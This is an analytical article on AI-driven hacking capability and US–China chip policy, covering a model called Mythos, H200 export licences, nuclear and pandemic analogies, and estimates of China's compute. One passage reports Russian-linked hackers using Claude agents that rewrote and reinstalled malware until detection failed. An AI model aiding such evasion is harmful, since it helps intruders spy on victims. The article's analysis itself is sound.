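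In one story, regulators let Z.ai publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. Anyone with enough computing power could run the model, and nobody could undo the release. Foreign companies would get an excellent model almost for free, and China would gain influence over the technology they use. But criminals and Beijing's political opponents would get it too. Chinese state-owned companies have notoriously poor security, and unlike Glasswing's members, they would have had no head start on attackers.

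Beijing could instead license the model in stages, starting with ministries and big state companies such as State Grid, then trusted private firms and eventually the public. ChinaTalk calls this "Glasswing with Chinese characteristics". It would give the most important organisations time to find and repair flaws. But officials might keep testing the model for a very long time, because they may be blamed for the next big attack if they approve a release and won't be blamed for slower economic growth if they delay it. China's intelligence service could use the same months to look for flaws in foreign systems.

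China's most restrictive option is to keep the full model inside the government and give the public a weakened one. China developed its first nuclear weapons and satellite in great secrecy, and a model is easier to hide than a factory. The researchers are harder to hide because the best ones are few and know each other, and many have worked abroad.

ChinaTalk's staff disagreed about the odds. Jordan Schneider, who runs it, gave staged licensing a 65% chance. One colleague gave it 45%, more than either of the other two outcomes, and another gave it and open release 45% each. Irene Zhang thought secrecy most likely, at 45%. These are informed guesses by people outside the Chinese government.

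Schneider reasons that publishing a powerful model brings China diffuse benefits, such as a better reputation abroad, while the harm falls on a security establishment that does not want everybody to be able to hack. That seems right about the incentives, but by July regulators did not appear to be acting on them. Z.ai had released GLM 5.2 and another Chinese lab, Moonshot, had released Kimi K3, both apparently without close official scrutiny.

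China requires companies to register AI models, but those rules are about politically unacceptable output and the power to sway public opinion. ChinaTalk found no sign that the government was checking new models for hacking ability. On 7 July Reuters reported that regulators were considering whether to bar the most powerful future models from public release or restrict them to use within China. Chinese labs frequently talk to regulators informally, so a lab might hold a model back even without a published rule.

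Washington's June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 set a precedent that Chinese officials could cite if they wanted to deny foreigners a Chinese model. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), a Chinese scholarly analysis published three days after the order, treated it as a new turn in American policy and noted that it came a day after Amodei published an essay on how to govern AI.

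### The H200 licences on paper

In 2026, the best chip a Chinese company could hope to buy legally to build its own Mythos was Nvidia's H200. The press reported in May that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy up to 75,000 of them each, subject to a cap on volume, independent testing and a 25% share of the revenue for the US government.

On 19 November Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and a supporter of tighter controls, used his powers under export law to publish AI chip licence records, as announced in the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The records cover December 2025 through May 2026, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

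By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 chips across 21 applications. Nvidia and its rival AMD had asked for more than 3.4 million. These figures, from PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), include AMD's MI325X, which is roughly comparable to the H200. They also include sales to foreign companies with Chinese parents, so some of the chips may not have been going to China.

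The approvals included:

- 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries
- 75,000 for Alibaba
- 43,000 for Baidu
- 4,000 for the carmaker BYD

The Pentagon has identified all four as having ties to the Chinese military.

So 75,000 was not a ceiling for every company. It may have been a ceiling for each licence, since Tencent got exactly twice that number, but the records as reported don't show whether it was. The other reported terms match the cap and testing in the January rule, except that the "revenue share" is legally a tariff.

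### How many chips arrived

U.S. records marked the licensed chips "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). In mid-July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

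The first substantial deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips came in the summer, when TikTok's owner ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). By early November, several large internet companies had about that many each. Another 600,000 or so were still in Hong Kong because Beijing had not let them into the mainland, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

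Nvidia said on 17 November that it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China in the quarter ending 25 October. It had then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

The $2.4 billion and the 600,000 chips are hard to reconcile. Dividing one by the other gives $4,000 a chip, about a third of the list price of a much weaker Nvidia card that Chinese companies were ordering in October. If an H200 cost around $30,000, roughly in line with what servers containing them sold for in China a year earlier, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 chips. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the Hong Kong chips as sales, or the estimate of the stockpile, which came from two unnamed people, is far too high.

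The evidence on deliveries to the mainland is stronger because the August and November reports agree. They suggest that tens of thousands of H200s had arrived by legal routes, probably fewer than a tenth of the number Washington approved. Small quantities also came through intermediaries, but nobody has published a count.

### Beijing's instructions to buyers

Trump said the chips hadn't sold because China "chose not to" buy them, and in November Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders". Trump was right about the Chinese government, but neither remark describes Chinese companies well. Nvidia and AMD would hardly have applied to sell 3.4 million chips without interested customers. Bessent could still be right that there were few firm orders, since a company that can't get its chips through customs has little reason to place one.

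The same Reuters report on the Hong Kong stockpile cites earlier reporting by The Information that in July Beijing told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training models. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. Officials wanted the companies to use Chinese processors first for inference.

Companies could keep the rest of their American allowance outside the mainland, for instance in Hong Kong, but this option was of little use. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that Hong Kong can't supply the power for the chips that have to stay there. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 600,000 of them would need 420 megawatts even without cooling.

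The split between training and inference is a sensible policy for Beijing. Chinese chips have yet to match the H200 for training, so the labs get American chips where they help most. Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers get the business of running the models, which grows with every new user. For the United States, the split is close to the worst outcome on both sides of the export debate. The chips go where Dwarkesh Patel feared they would do the most harm, and Jensen Huang doesn't get the large, lasting market that was supposed to make the harm worthwhile. The number of chips is small enough to limit both effects.

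Nvidia shipped its first H200 chips to China in August but still forecast no data-centre revenue there (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*). Colette Kress, who became interim chief executive when Huang resigned in November, did not explain why the company then stopped all shipments or say whether they would resume.

Beijing's import limits may explain why Nvidia halted H200 sales to China, but political pressure in the United States may too. Nvidia announced the halt on the same day as a new committee to oversee its compliance with national security rules and export controls, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA больше не будет продавать Китаю ускорители H200* (2026). The allegations about Huang and a suspected Chinese agent were only days old, and Congress was discussing new chip laws. Under these conditions, Nvidia might give up a few billion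 dollars of Chinese sales even if Beijing were eager to buy. Sales after 17 November therefore can't be counted as evidence about Chinese demand.

### Orders for a weaker card

In October the Chinese companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered a different Nvidia product, the RTX Pro 5500 graphics card. They asked for more than three million, worth over $35 billion at list price, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). The card is designed for powerful desktop computers and is slow enough to comply with American export rules. The buyers mostly want it for inference, the work for which Beijing prefers Chinese chips.

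Chinese developers still want millions of Nvidia's cards after years of export controls and official encouragement to stop using them. At first sight, this strongly supports Huang's forecast that they will stay with Nvidia if they are allowed to.

The size of the orders is misleading, though. *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* (Kwon, 2026) reports that total Chinese orders had passed six million cards, while Nvidia could make at most three million for the whole world in 2027. *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) notes that Nvidia may fill only 5% to 10% of the orders. Buyers who expect to receive a tenth of what they order have reason to order ten times what they need. The cards had also not shipped yet, and commercial deliveries were due in early 2027.

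Kwon also describes the RTX 6000D, a card with similar performance that Nvidia offered China in mid-2025 and that also complied with the export rules. Chinese companies mostly refused it because they thought it was too expensive for what it could do. Nvidia has since discontinued it, and its price in China has doubled.

Both cards run CUDA, the Nvidia software that Huang's lock-in argument depends on. If CUDA were the main reason Chinese companies ordered the later card in 2026, they should also have bought the earlier one in 2025. Kwon attributes the change to a worsening shortage of compute and to export controls that showed no sign of ending. The orders are therefore good evidence that Chinese companies are short of chips, but weaker evidence that they are locked in to Nvidia's.

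By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than six million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, roughly three times as much as a year earlier. This, too, could reflect a shortage of substitutes as well as a strong preference for the H200.

### Why the offer failed to win China back

Huang told Patel in April that it was not too late to undo some of the damage controls had done to Nvidia's position. The H200 offer was a poor test of that claim, and its result has at least three possible explanations.

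One explanation is that the chips came too late. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) argues that domestic chips had already cornered the market. This is more plausible as a claim about the government than about developers. Beijing can turn away several hundred thousand American chips partly because Chinese companies now make their own, and a few years ago it would have had much less to offer in their place. But it is hard to believe that Chinese companies had lost interest in the H200 when its price had tripled.

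Huang blames the controls. After watching Washington block the H20 and then allow it again, Chinese companies and their government would be unwise to depend on American permission. But if controls were the whole problem, relaxing them should have helped, and Beijing responded to the January rule by setting its own limits. Huang could fairly answer that the rule did not restore normal trade. It came with a cap, a tariff and a review process that Nvidia says took more than half a year, while members of Congress were working to reverse the rule.

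Or Beijing might have wanted independence whatever Washington did. In 2015, its industrial plan Made in China 2025 called for far more domestic chip production, seven years before the first export controls covering the whole country. But by Huang's figures, Nvidia still had 95% of its Chinese market before the controls took effect, so the plan had clearly not persuaded many Chinese AI companies to switch to domestic chips.

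The best explanation is probably a combination of the last two. The Chinese government wanted its own chip industry all along, and American controls gave Chinese companies a reason to go along with it. If so, selling more chips now might persuade the companies, which have always been the main focus of Huang's argument, but would do little to persuade the government, which decides what gets through customs.

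If Beijing lifted its import limits, sales of the H200s in Hong Kong could help separate these explanations. If the chips still went unsold, that would show that developers had moved on and the offer had come too late. If they sold out at high prices, that would show that the government had been holding back demand, but the demand would have to outlast the shortage of Chinese chips to count as lock-in.

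One could judge how much the controls mattered by comparing chips with foreign products that Washington never restricted. If Beijing pushed Chinese companies just as hard and as early to give up foreign databases or office software, that would suggest it wanted independence anyway. If the pressure on chip buyers rose sharply after each new American rule, the controls would deserve more of the blame. Internal purchasing instructions from before October 2022 would be especially useful, because they could not have been a response to the rules issued that month.

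Lock-in is easiest to see in whether Chinese labs now design new models first for Huawei's chips or for Nvidia's. The H200s delivered to ByteDance and Tencent could also provide a small test. If teams that had already moved their work to Chinese processors moved it back, Huang would be right that the habit of using Nvidia's chips is strong and that it is not too late for Nvidia to regain them. If they used the H200s only for training and left their other work on Chinese processors, Nvidia would have sold some chips without regaining much of a hold on its customers.

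## Is Mythos comparable to an atomic bomb?

Before Zhou Hongyi compared Mythos Preview to a nuclear weapon, ChinaTalk asked in an April headline whether someone had just discovered "the A-bomb of cyber". Its host, Jordan Schneider, put the question to Ben Buchanan, who advises Anthropic, and Michael Sulmeyer. If the answer is yes, selling China the chips to build such a model is very hard to defend.

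Officials were comparing hacking to nuclear weapons long before Mythos. Cirenza (2016) recalls in *The flawed analogy between nuclear and cyber deterrence* that China's General Fang Fenghui and the American secretary of state John Kerry both did so in 2013. Buchanan and Sulmeyer had already contributed to Perkovich and Levite's *Understanding Cyber Conflict*, a 2017 book about such comparisons.

### The arguments in April

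Both guests called the model a major advance. When Sulmeyer spoke to one of the original developers of a program in which Mythos had found an old flaw, the developer was silent. Nearly everyone had assumed that the code was secure.

But they agreed that although Mythos would change how each side plays, "it's still the same game". Sulmeyer described the game as a race between attackers who exploit a flaw and defenders who find it, fix it and get the fix onto people's machines. Mythos speeds up both sides, but it helps defenders much less with getting fixes installed.

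Sulmeyer also went through the five stages of an intrusion described by Rob Joyce, a former head of the National Security Agency's (NSA) hacking unit. The intruder scouts the target, gets in, stays in, moves through the network and causes an effect. Sulmeyer thought AI would help at every stage, but perhaps most with staying in, because an intruder has to blend in with normal activity and keep adapting. He thought it might help least with causing an effect, which is the defining feature of an atomic bomb.

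Naveen Krishnan, a Harvard fellow and Navy Reserve intelligence officer, defends the comparison in *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb* (2026). He concedes that no software exploit has killed people on the scale of a nuclear weapon, but argues that the two are comparable as tools of coercion. Nuclear weapons let a state force concessions from another without first defeating it in battle, and he expects models like Mythos to give nearly anyone a coercive power that only the strongest governments used to have.

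Ransomware gangs already coerce hospitals and companies by locking their files, so Krishnan is right that hackers can have the power to coerce. But if nearly anyone has that power, a victim who gives in to one attacker is no safer from the next. Nuclear threats work partly because few states can make them and the target knows whose demands to meet.

### Monopoly and secrecy

Schneider pointed out that the United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years. Anthropic expected other developers to catch up within about a year.

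Even a four-year monopoly on Mythos would have differed from the American monopoly on the atomic bomb. American bombs still worked after the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. But a second country with a model like Mythos would search the same programs as the first, find many of the same flaws and repair them, and the first country's exploits for those flaws would stop working.

Secrecy therefore matters much more to a hacker than to a nuclear power. A state that had found a thousand zero-days would want nobody to know. The world learned of the atomic bomb when the United States used it, and people understood its power at once. *Cyber Threats, Nuclear Analogies?* (2017) quotes Eleanor Roosevelt writing on 8 August 1945, before the bombing of Nagasaki, that such weapons could destroy whole cities at one blow.

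Schneider also suggested comparing Mythos to the German submarines of 1942, which did enormous damage until the Allies adapted. This seems closer than the bomb because it describes an attacker who has a large advantage while the other side is unprepared.

Cirenza pointed out that a cyberattack that would have worked yesterday may fail today if a network administrator has patched the flaw it relies on. Defenders have no comparable way to disable a nuclear warhead. But installing a patch on every vulnerable machine takes time. According to Krishnan, the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017 grew out of hacking tools leaked from the NSA. Microsoft had published a patch for the main flaw before either attack, but many machines still lacked it.

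### Signalling and shaping

As an academic, Buchanan distinguished between signalling and shaping. In a card game, signalling means trying to change how an opponent plays a hand, while shaping means stealing a card or stacking the deck. Nuclear weapons are mostly for signalling, since their owners hope never to use them. Buchanan thinks that hacking is much better suited to shaping, and that Mythos does not change this.

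A state can't show an opponent a particular exploit without helping the opponent block it. Mythos might make such demonstrations a little easier. A state that took months to find one flaw would not want to give it away, but a state with such a model could reveal a few and let its opponent assume there were more. Buchanan grants that the model may have some value for brandishing.

However, a wargame suggests that disbelief is not the main obstacle. In *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, Booth and Reddie (2026) describe Tantalus, a game their team designed to observe deterrence directly. Each player chooses an action, hears the other players' threats, and can then change the choice. If a player gives up a planned attack after a threat, the researchers can see that the threat worked. They can rarely see this in real life, because when no attack comes, there may never have been a plan to attack.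 The data came from 394 games with 1,090 players.

Threats to retaliate by hacking changed players' minds less often than nuclear threats did. Booth and Reddie infer that the players believed the hacking threats but feared them less. Players planning a hack were as easy to deter as players planning a conventional attack, but opponents tried to deter them much less often.

If real leaders behave like players in a game, which they may not, a Chinese Mythos would be a weaker deterrent than Zhou hopes. Washington and Beijing could also deter some hacking with threats they can already make, such as sanctions, whether or not they have the best model.

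The United States has hacked the systems that guide North Korea's test missiles, an approach between signalling and shaping. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the hacking demonstrated American capability and avoided escalation, but failed to halt the weapons programme.

Shaping is hard to see from outside. In June the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had sent about half a dozen engineers to the NSA to help it use Mythos. *АНБ готує Anthropic Mythos для використання в кіберопераціях* (Сизов, 2026) reports that it was unclear whether the agency was using the model to hack anyone. That will probably stay unclear if the agency is using the model well.

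### A Ukraine with Mythos

Schneider asked whether Ukraine would fight very differently if it had Mythos and Russia did not. He chose this war because the two countries have probably hacked each other with fewer restraints than any other pair, yet hacking seems to have mattered little at the front.

Sulmeyer thought the model could give Ukraine the advantage. He distinguished hacking from electronic warfare, such as jamming a drone's radio link, which has had important effects on the battlefield. Russia opened its 2022 invasion with a hack of the Viasat satellite network, but in his view it never really exploited the success.

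Ukraine could use Mythos to find flaws in the software behind Russian railways, fuel depots or military email. On Buchanan's view of hacking, Ukraine should then enter those systems quietly and stay there. It would read the train timetables and use them to send drones to attack the trains. The drones would do the damage, with Mythos making them more useful. The political scientists Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) wrote in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* that hacking usually complements other kinds of power and that people exaggerate its potential as a substitute for weapons of mass destruction.

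Ukraine could also try to do damage directly, for instance by cutting off electricity. Russia's attempts show how hard this is. In December 2015 its hackers caused a blackout in Ukraine through a complicated manual operation. A year later they used an automated tool, Crash Override, but the power went out for only about an hour. Buchanan thinks Mythos or a successor might succeed where Crash Override did not.

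Glasswing would gradually reduce Ukraine's advantage, because Russians can install its public patches as easily as Chinese banks can. Ukraine would keep its advantage mainly in programs that only Russians use and in equipment that nobody updates. A government that wanted to arm Ukraine with the model would be tempted to hold back some patches, which would leave its own hospitals exposed to anyone else who found the same flaws.

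Russia too could use AI in cyberattacks without Mythos. In September Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude to spy on Ukrainian government agencies and drone makers. It linked them to Midnight Blizzard, a group the United States and Britain connect to the Russian state, according to The Insider's *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine* (2026). The hackers targeted more than 20 organisations and copied the mailboxes of at least two companies that make drone parts. When security software detected their malware, AI agents rewrote and reinstalled it until nothing detected it. Sulmeyer had expected AI to help most at this stage of an attack, when hackers try to keep their access to a network.

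InternetUA's *Anthropic зірвала масштабну російську кібершпигунську кампанію проти України* (2026) reports that Anthropic found no use of its Mythos or Fable models in any of the malicious hacking it uncovered between December 2025 and August 2026. The Russian cyberespionage campaign against Ukraine used weaker models. Unlike an atomic bomb, the best hacking model has a comparable substitute, because a country without it can use the second best.

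If Ukraine alone had nuclear weapons, it could probably end the war by threatening Moscow. The advantage Sulmeyer had in mind is far smaller.

### Attack and defence

Unlike an atomic bomb, a model that finds flaws for an attacker can also help the owner find and repair them. American agencies tried this on their own classified systems. An official told the Associated Press that Mythos had found weaknesses there within hours, though this did not mean that it could exploit them, according to InternetUA's *ШІ від Anthropic “зламав” секретні системи США за кілька годин* (2026). Senator Mark Warner had made the more alarming claim at a hearing that the model broke into nearly all of the systems, but in both accounts the agencies learned of weaknesses they could repair.

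Krishnan still expects attackers to win for the next few years. An attacker needs one usable flaw, while a defender has to find and fix every flaw in every system. Defenders also have to test each patch and get it approved.

He is right about slow patching, but one flaw is often not enough for an attack. In Linux, Mythos had to chain several together, and an intruder who gets in still has to avoid notice and reach something valuable. The defender also decides how the network is laid out, and doesn't need AI to separate office computers from the systems that run machinery. Sulmeyer said far too few organisations do this. The guests recalled that big American banks became serious about security only after Iranian attacks in 2012, though they could already have bought protection against some of those attacks.

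Buchanan hoped that if defenders got such models first, the world could get through a dangerous transition to a time when new code is mostly secure. He thought programmers might one day rely on formal methods, which prove mathematically that code does what it should. Sulmeyer doubted that society would manage the transition. He proposed checking after six months whether Glasswing had led to about 10,000 patches for serious flaws, and whether intruders were finding their work any harder.

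Six months and a day after the launch, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its partners had found many flaws, but "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Anthropic had a reason to stress how much work was left, because it was announcing a new programme to protect power grids, water systems and open-source software. But it also had a reason to praise Glasswing, which makes the admission more believable.

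China might also use such a model defensively, and could do so while spying. Buchanan doubted that China would let defenders use it first, but a guest on a later ChinaTalk programme expected Beijing to run its own version of Glasswing, starting with government systems.

Faster attacks also put pressure on defenders to let software act alone. Sulmeyer thinks it isn't enough for a model on a military network to alert a person, who may respond too late. He expects a difficult argument over how much a model should do by itself. In Scott Bessent's broadest description of the Shenzhen understanding, people take part in any military decision that AI makes. That would seem to forbid the defence Sulmeyer has in mind.

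### NotPetya as a measure of harm

The Hiroshima bomb killed tens of thousands of people. Buchanan thinks the most damaging destructive cyberattack in history is probably still NotPetya, which Russia launched in 2017 and which spread automatically from machine to machine. He put the damage at more than $10 billion, about one three-thousandth of annual US economic output, and the losses fell on companies in many countries.

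A future cyberattack could be worse than NotPetya. Buchanan noted that the most powerful past attacks already depended on automation, and a model that can plan its own way through a network automates much more. But Cirenza's point about certainty still applies, because an attacker can't be sure whether a hack will do nothing, work as intended or spread far beyond its target. President Obama told Cirenza that nuclear explosions either happen or don't, whereas in cyberspace "there are all sorts of gradations".

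Cirenza also described conditions that might one day make the comparison hold. Societies would have to depend on computers so heavily that an attack could kill very large numbers of people. The attack would have to be certain to work, only a few states could have the means to carry it out, and those states would need a shared understanding of how to use them. Mythos makes that degree of dependence a little more likely, but it makes it much less likely that only a few states will have the means, because comparable models will spread.

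Hacking could most plausibly cause harm on a nuclear scale by interfering with nuclear weapons. Gartzke and Lindsay examine a crisis in which one country has hacked another's nuclear command system. The victim may not know that its weapons won't work, so it stands firm, while the hacker thinks it can safely push harder. Amodei worries in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI could attack the satellites that detect missile launches. He was writing about systems much more powerful than Mythos Preview, and none of the model's published tests showed abilities close to this.

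### Small groups and the pandemic comparison

Terrorists have never built an atomic bomb, largely because the fissile material is so hard to make, but they could copy a stolen model in hours if they had somewhere to run it. Buchanan cited Voidlink, a case from early 2026 in which he said a very small group, perhaps one person, had used AI to write all the code for a ransomware operation.

He was more worried about what terrorists would do with such a model than about North Korea, which mostly wants money. States usually want to spy unnoticed, while terrorists want to cause disruption. The American focus on China and Russia had pushed terrorists down to fifth on the list of priorities. After hackers disrupted fuel supplies on the East Coast in 2021, the Atlantic Council argued that policymakers would learn more from counter-terrorism than from the Cold War. Mythos strengthens that argument,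 because it is harder to know whom to threaten when more people can carry out an attack.

In a 17 April episode of *WarTalk*, Schneider (2026) returned to the subject and asked whether Mythos was a "cyber nuke" or better compared to a pandemic. The episode also covered which allies should get access, including Ukraine, South Korea and Japan.

The pandemic comparison fits attacks like NotPetya well. Such malware spreads across borders, does the most harm where people have not protected themselves, and can come back to hurt the country that released it. A patch works somewhat like a vaccine, since each patched machine is one fewer from which the infection can spread. The comparison is poor for espionage, however, because spies choose a specific target, such as a ministry, and may read its mail undetected for years.

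The two comparisons also lead to opposite conclusions about a rival's weaknesses. In an arms race, a country gains when its rival is vulnerable, but in a pandemic it has reason to want the rival's hospital staff vaccinated, because the disease will spread across borders.

### Verification and norms

Nuclear powers can count one another's missiles, but Booth and Reddie point out that in hacking, a state often can't tell what its opponent can do or where it has hidden malware. It may also be unable to tell whether an intruder is spying or preparing an attack until the attack comes, because the same break-in can serve both purposes. That uncertainty would make the most natural bargain unworkable, in which both sides keep spying but promise not to sabotage power stations.

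Sulmeyer suspected that it might already be too late for such bargains over AI. About ten years ago, Israeli colleagues told him that the Americans had missed their chance to set international norms for hacking. They said the time to propose limits is when you are ahead and the other side doesn't yet see how much it would be giving up. By this reasoning, a lead in AI would be most useful for diplomacy early on.

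### Chips and enriched uranium

For chip exports, whether chips are like the material for a bomb matters more than whether Mythos is like a bomb. In his interview with Jensen Huang, Patel compared compute to enriched uranium, saying that uranium has good and bad uses but the United States still doesn't want to send it to other countries. Huang, who had just called comparisons with nuclear weapons "lunacy", called this one "lousy". When Patel raised it again, Huang answered, "it's a chip that they can make themselves." Patel had acknowledged that compute was not a nuclear weapon, but said that it "enables a weapon of a kind".

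The comparison does show that a product's good uses are not enough to justify selling it to a rival. Huang's later reply doesn't address this point. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons* quotes him telling a Stanford class that a billion people have Nvidia's graphics processors and that he recommends them to his family, but doesn't recommend atomic bombs to anyone. This is a good answer to the claim that a graphics card is itself a bomb. One reader commented that a single processor is more like 0.001% of a bomb factory, which is closer to what Patel meant.

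Huang also said the Chinese military would avoid American AI technology, as the Pentagon avoids China's. Tom's Hardware notes that Chinese universities with deep ties to the country's military industry have nevertheless acquired servers with Nvidia's A100 chips.

The comparison doesn't show how dangerous chips are, and some facts about uranium weaken Patel's conclusion. Countries export enriched uranium. Fuel for most power reactors contains less than 5% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while a weapon usually needs around 90%. No amount of the fuel will make a bomb without further enrichment, so exporters can sell it and have inspectors check that nobody enriches it.

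Huang himself says that China can make up for slower chips by using more of them. If so, the total amount of compute matters more than the speed of each chip, and selling a slower chip gives much less protection than selling a lower grade of uranium. Huang argues that weak chips are enough in order to show that controls are useless, but his argument also makes selling weak chips look more dangerous.

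Inspection also works less well for chips than for uranium. An inspector can weigh uranium to check whether any is missing, but counting chips does not show what they have been running.

Huang's point that China can make its own chips is a better objection than "lunacy", but it holds only if China can make enough of them. The Next Web (2026) reported in June that servers with Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, cost about $1 million on China's grey market, nearly double the American list price. Buyers would be unlikely to pay that much and risk legal trouble if equally good Chinese chips were easy to get.

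### Boeing's missile casings

Amodei compared chip exports to China with selling North Korea nuclear weapons and then boasting that Boeing made the casings. The chips correspond to the weapons themselves, though people can easily misremember them as the casings. He was mocking the argument that chip sales help America "win" by spreading its technology stack.

Amodei is right that selling an enemy a terrible weapon is no better because an American company made part of it. Huang therefore can't defend chip sales only by listing the benefits to American industry. But Amodei's joking comparison assumes that the harm is enormous, so it won't persuade someone who thinks an H200 is far less dangerous than a warhead.

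Dario Amodei's main argument against selling chips to China is about timing. He thinks China is several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity, and that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" will probably be created during those years. If both claims are true, selling chips now could do lasting harm. He wrote this in January, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the model is at most an early sign that he might be right about the timing.

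Amodei doesn't treat AI like nuclear weapons in other respects. His company sells it to the public, and in the same essay he calls it a high priority to help democracies under attack, such as Ukraine, use AI to defend themselves. His position makes more sense as a fear that dictatorships will have more powerful AI than their opponents. That fear would be a reason to limit China's share of the world's compute even if chips aren't comparable to bombs.

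Huang thinks such comparisons are themselves harmful. He told Patel that if people come to see AI as a kind of nuclear bomb, they will hate and fear it, which would not help the United States. Huang sells chips, so he has a financial reason to say this whether or not it is true. But Cirenza, who did not sell chips, also warned that thinking about hacking almost entirely in nuclear terms leaves leaders with too few ideas.

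### Policy if the comparisons hold in part

If chips are like uranium only because they are dangerous and have many good uses, the natural policy is to regulate the trade and limit the total. John Moolenaar's proposal to hold China to 10% of American compute is closer to this than the January rule, which limits the speed of each chip and caps shipments as a share of American sales. Regulation would also require inspectors in Chinese data centres. Beijing might well refuse them, and Washington would then have to choose between selling without inspection and not selling.

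If Mythos is like the bomb mainly in giving its first owner a temporary advantage, the purpose of chip controls is to gain time for patching, and the government also has to help operators that can't use that time to patch. Krishnan wants Anthropic to set aside some of its Glasswing credits for water companies, hospitals and others that are short of money. He also suggests the Federal Aviation Administration as a model, since it can ground a whole fleet at once when it finds a dangerous fault.

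If a pandemic is the closer comparison, the United States has reason to help Chinese hospitals and banks fix their software even while it withholds chips. It could share patches and warnings without handing over a model that could also be used to attack.

A government that took the bomb comparison literally might instead stockpile software flaws as weapons. US officials already use a procedure called the vulnerabilities equities process to decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it for spying. Buchanan sees Glasswing as one of the first attempts by a private company to run a similar process. The case for telling the software maker gets stronger as more countries acquire models like Mythos, because a flaw one country finds is less likely to stay secret from the others.

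## Does China have the compute for such a model?

Jensen Huang told Patel that the computing power behind Mythos Preview was "abundantly available in China". Ben Buchanan thought such a model needed a lot of computing power. Patel cited estimates that China could produce a tenth as much as the United States.

They may all be partly right, because the debate combines three questions: whether China could train one such model, how soon, and how widely it could use the model afterwards. A country might have enough chips to train the model but need years to do it, or it might train the model quickly but have too few chips to run many copies.

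### How much compute Mythos took

The best public estimate of the compute used to train Mythos Preview is a guess. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, speculated from Anthropic's overall supply of compute that training took around 10²⁷ operations (a 1 followed by 27 zeros), each a single addition or multiplication. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, which quotes him, found no reliable estimates for recent models.

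In early 2025 Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 had taken less than 10²⁶ operations and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that future models would be much bigger (Willison, 2025). A figure of 10²⁷ operations for Mythos is consistent with that, but so is one several times higher or lower.

If the guess is about right, Huang and Buchanan disagree less than they seem to. The long-run trend in training compute would put a leading model at about 10²⁷ operations by now, so Huang could fairly call that much compute mundane for an American lab. It would still be huge for a lab in Beijing. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that a model the Chinese company Meituan says it trained on Chinese chips used about a hundredth as much.

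### How much compute China has

Analysts usually count compute in H100-equivalents, which means dividing a chip's top speed by that of Nvidia's H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up every known route by which Chinese companies get chips, leaving out H200 orders that were still pending:

| Route | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
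| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

About 1.8 million of these are in China. A colleague of the author instead estimated how much compute China's AI companies would need for their work, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. They compared results only after both had finished. The match is encouraging, but both methods involve a lot of guessing, and the author would be shocked if the total were accurate to much better than a factor of ten.

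Patel's figure of a tenth is fairly accurate. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72% in the United States, so China has about a seventh of the American total. Huang said in the same interview that the United States had "100x more than anywhere else in the world", which would mean China has far less compute than Patel suggested.

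Smuggling is one of the least certain parts of the count. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, well above ChinaTalk's figure, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, most of China's AI compute would have been smuggled. One clue is a gap in customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. New evidence can also change the estimates substantially. ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after news broke of an alleged plot to sell China $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips.

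### What Huawei can make

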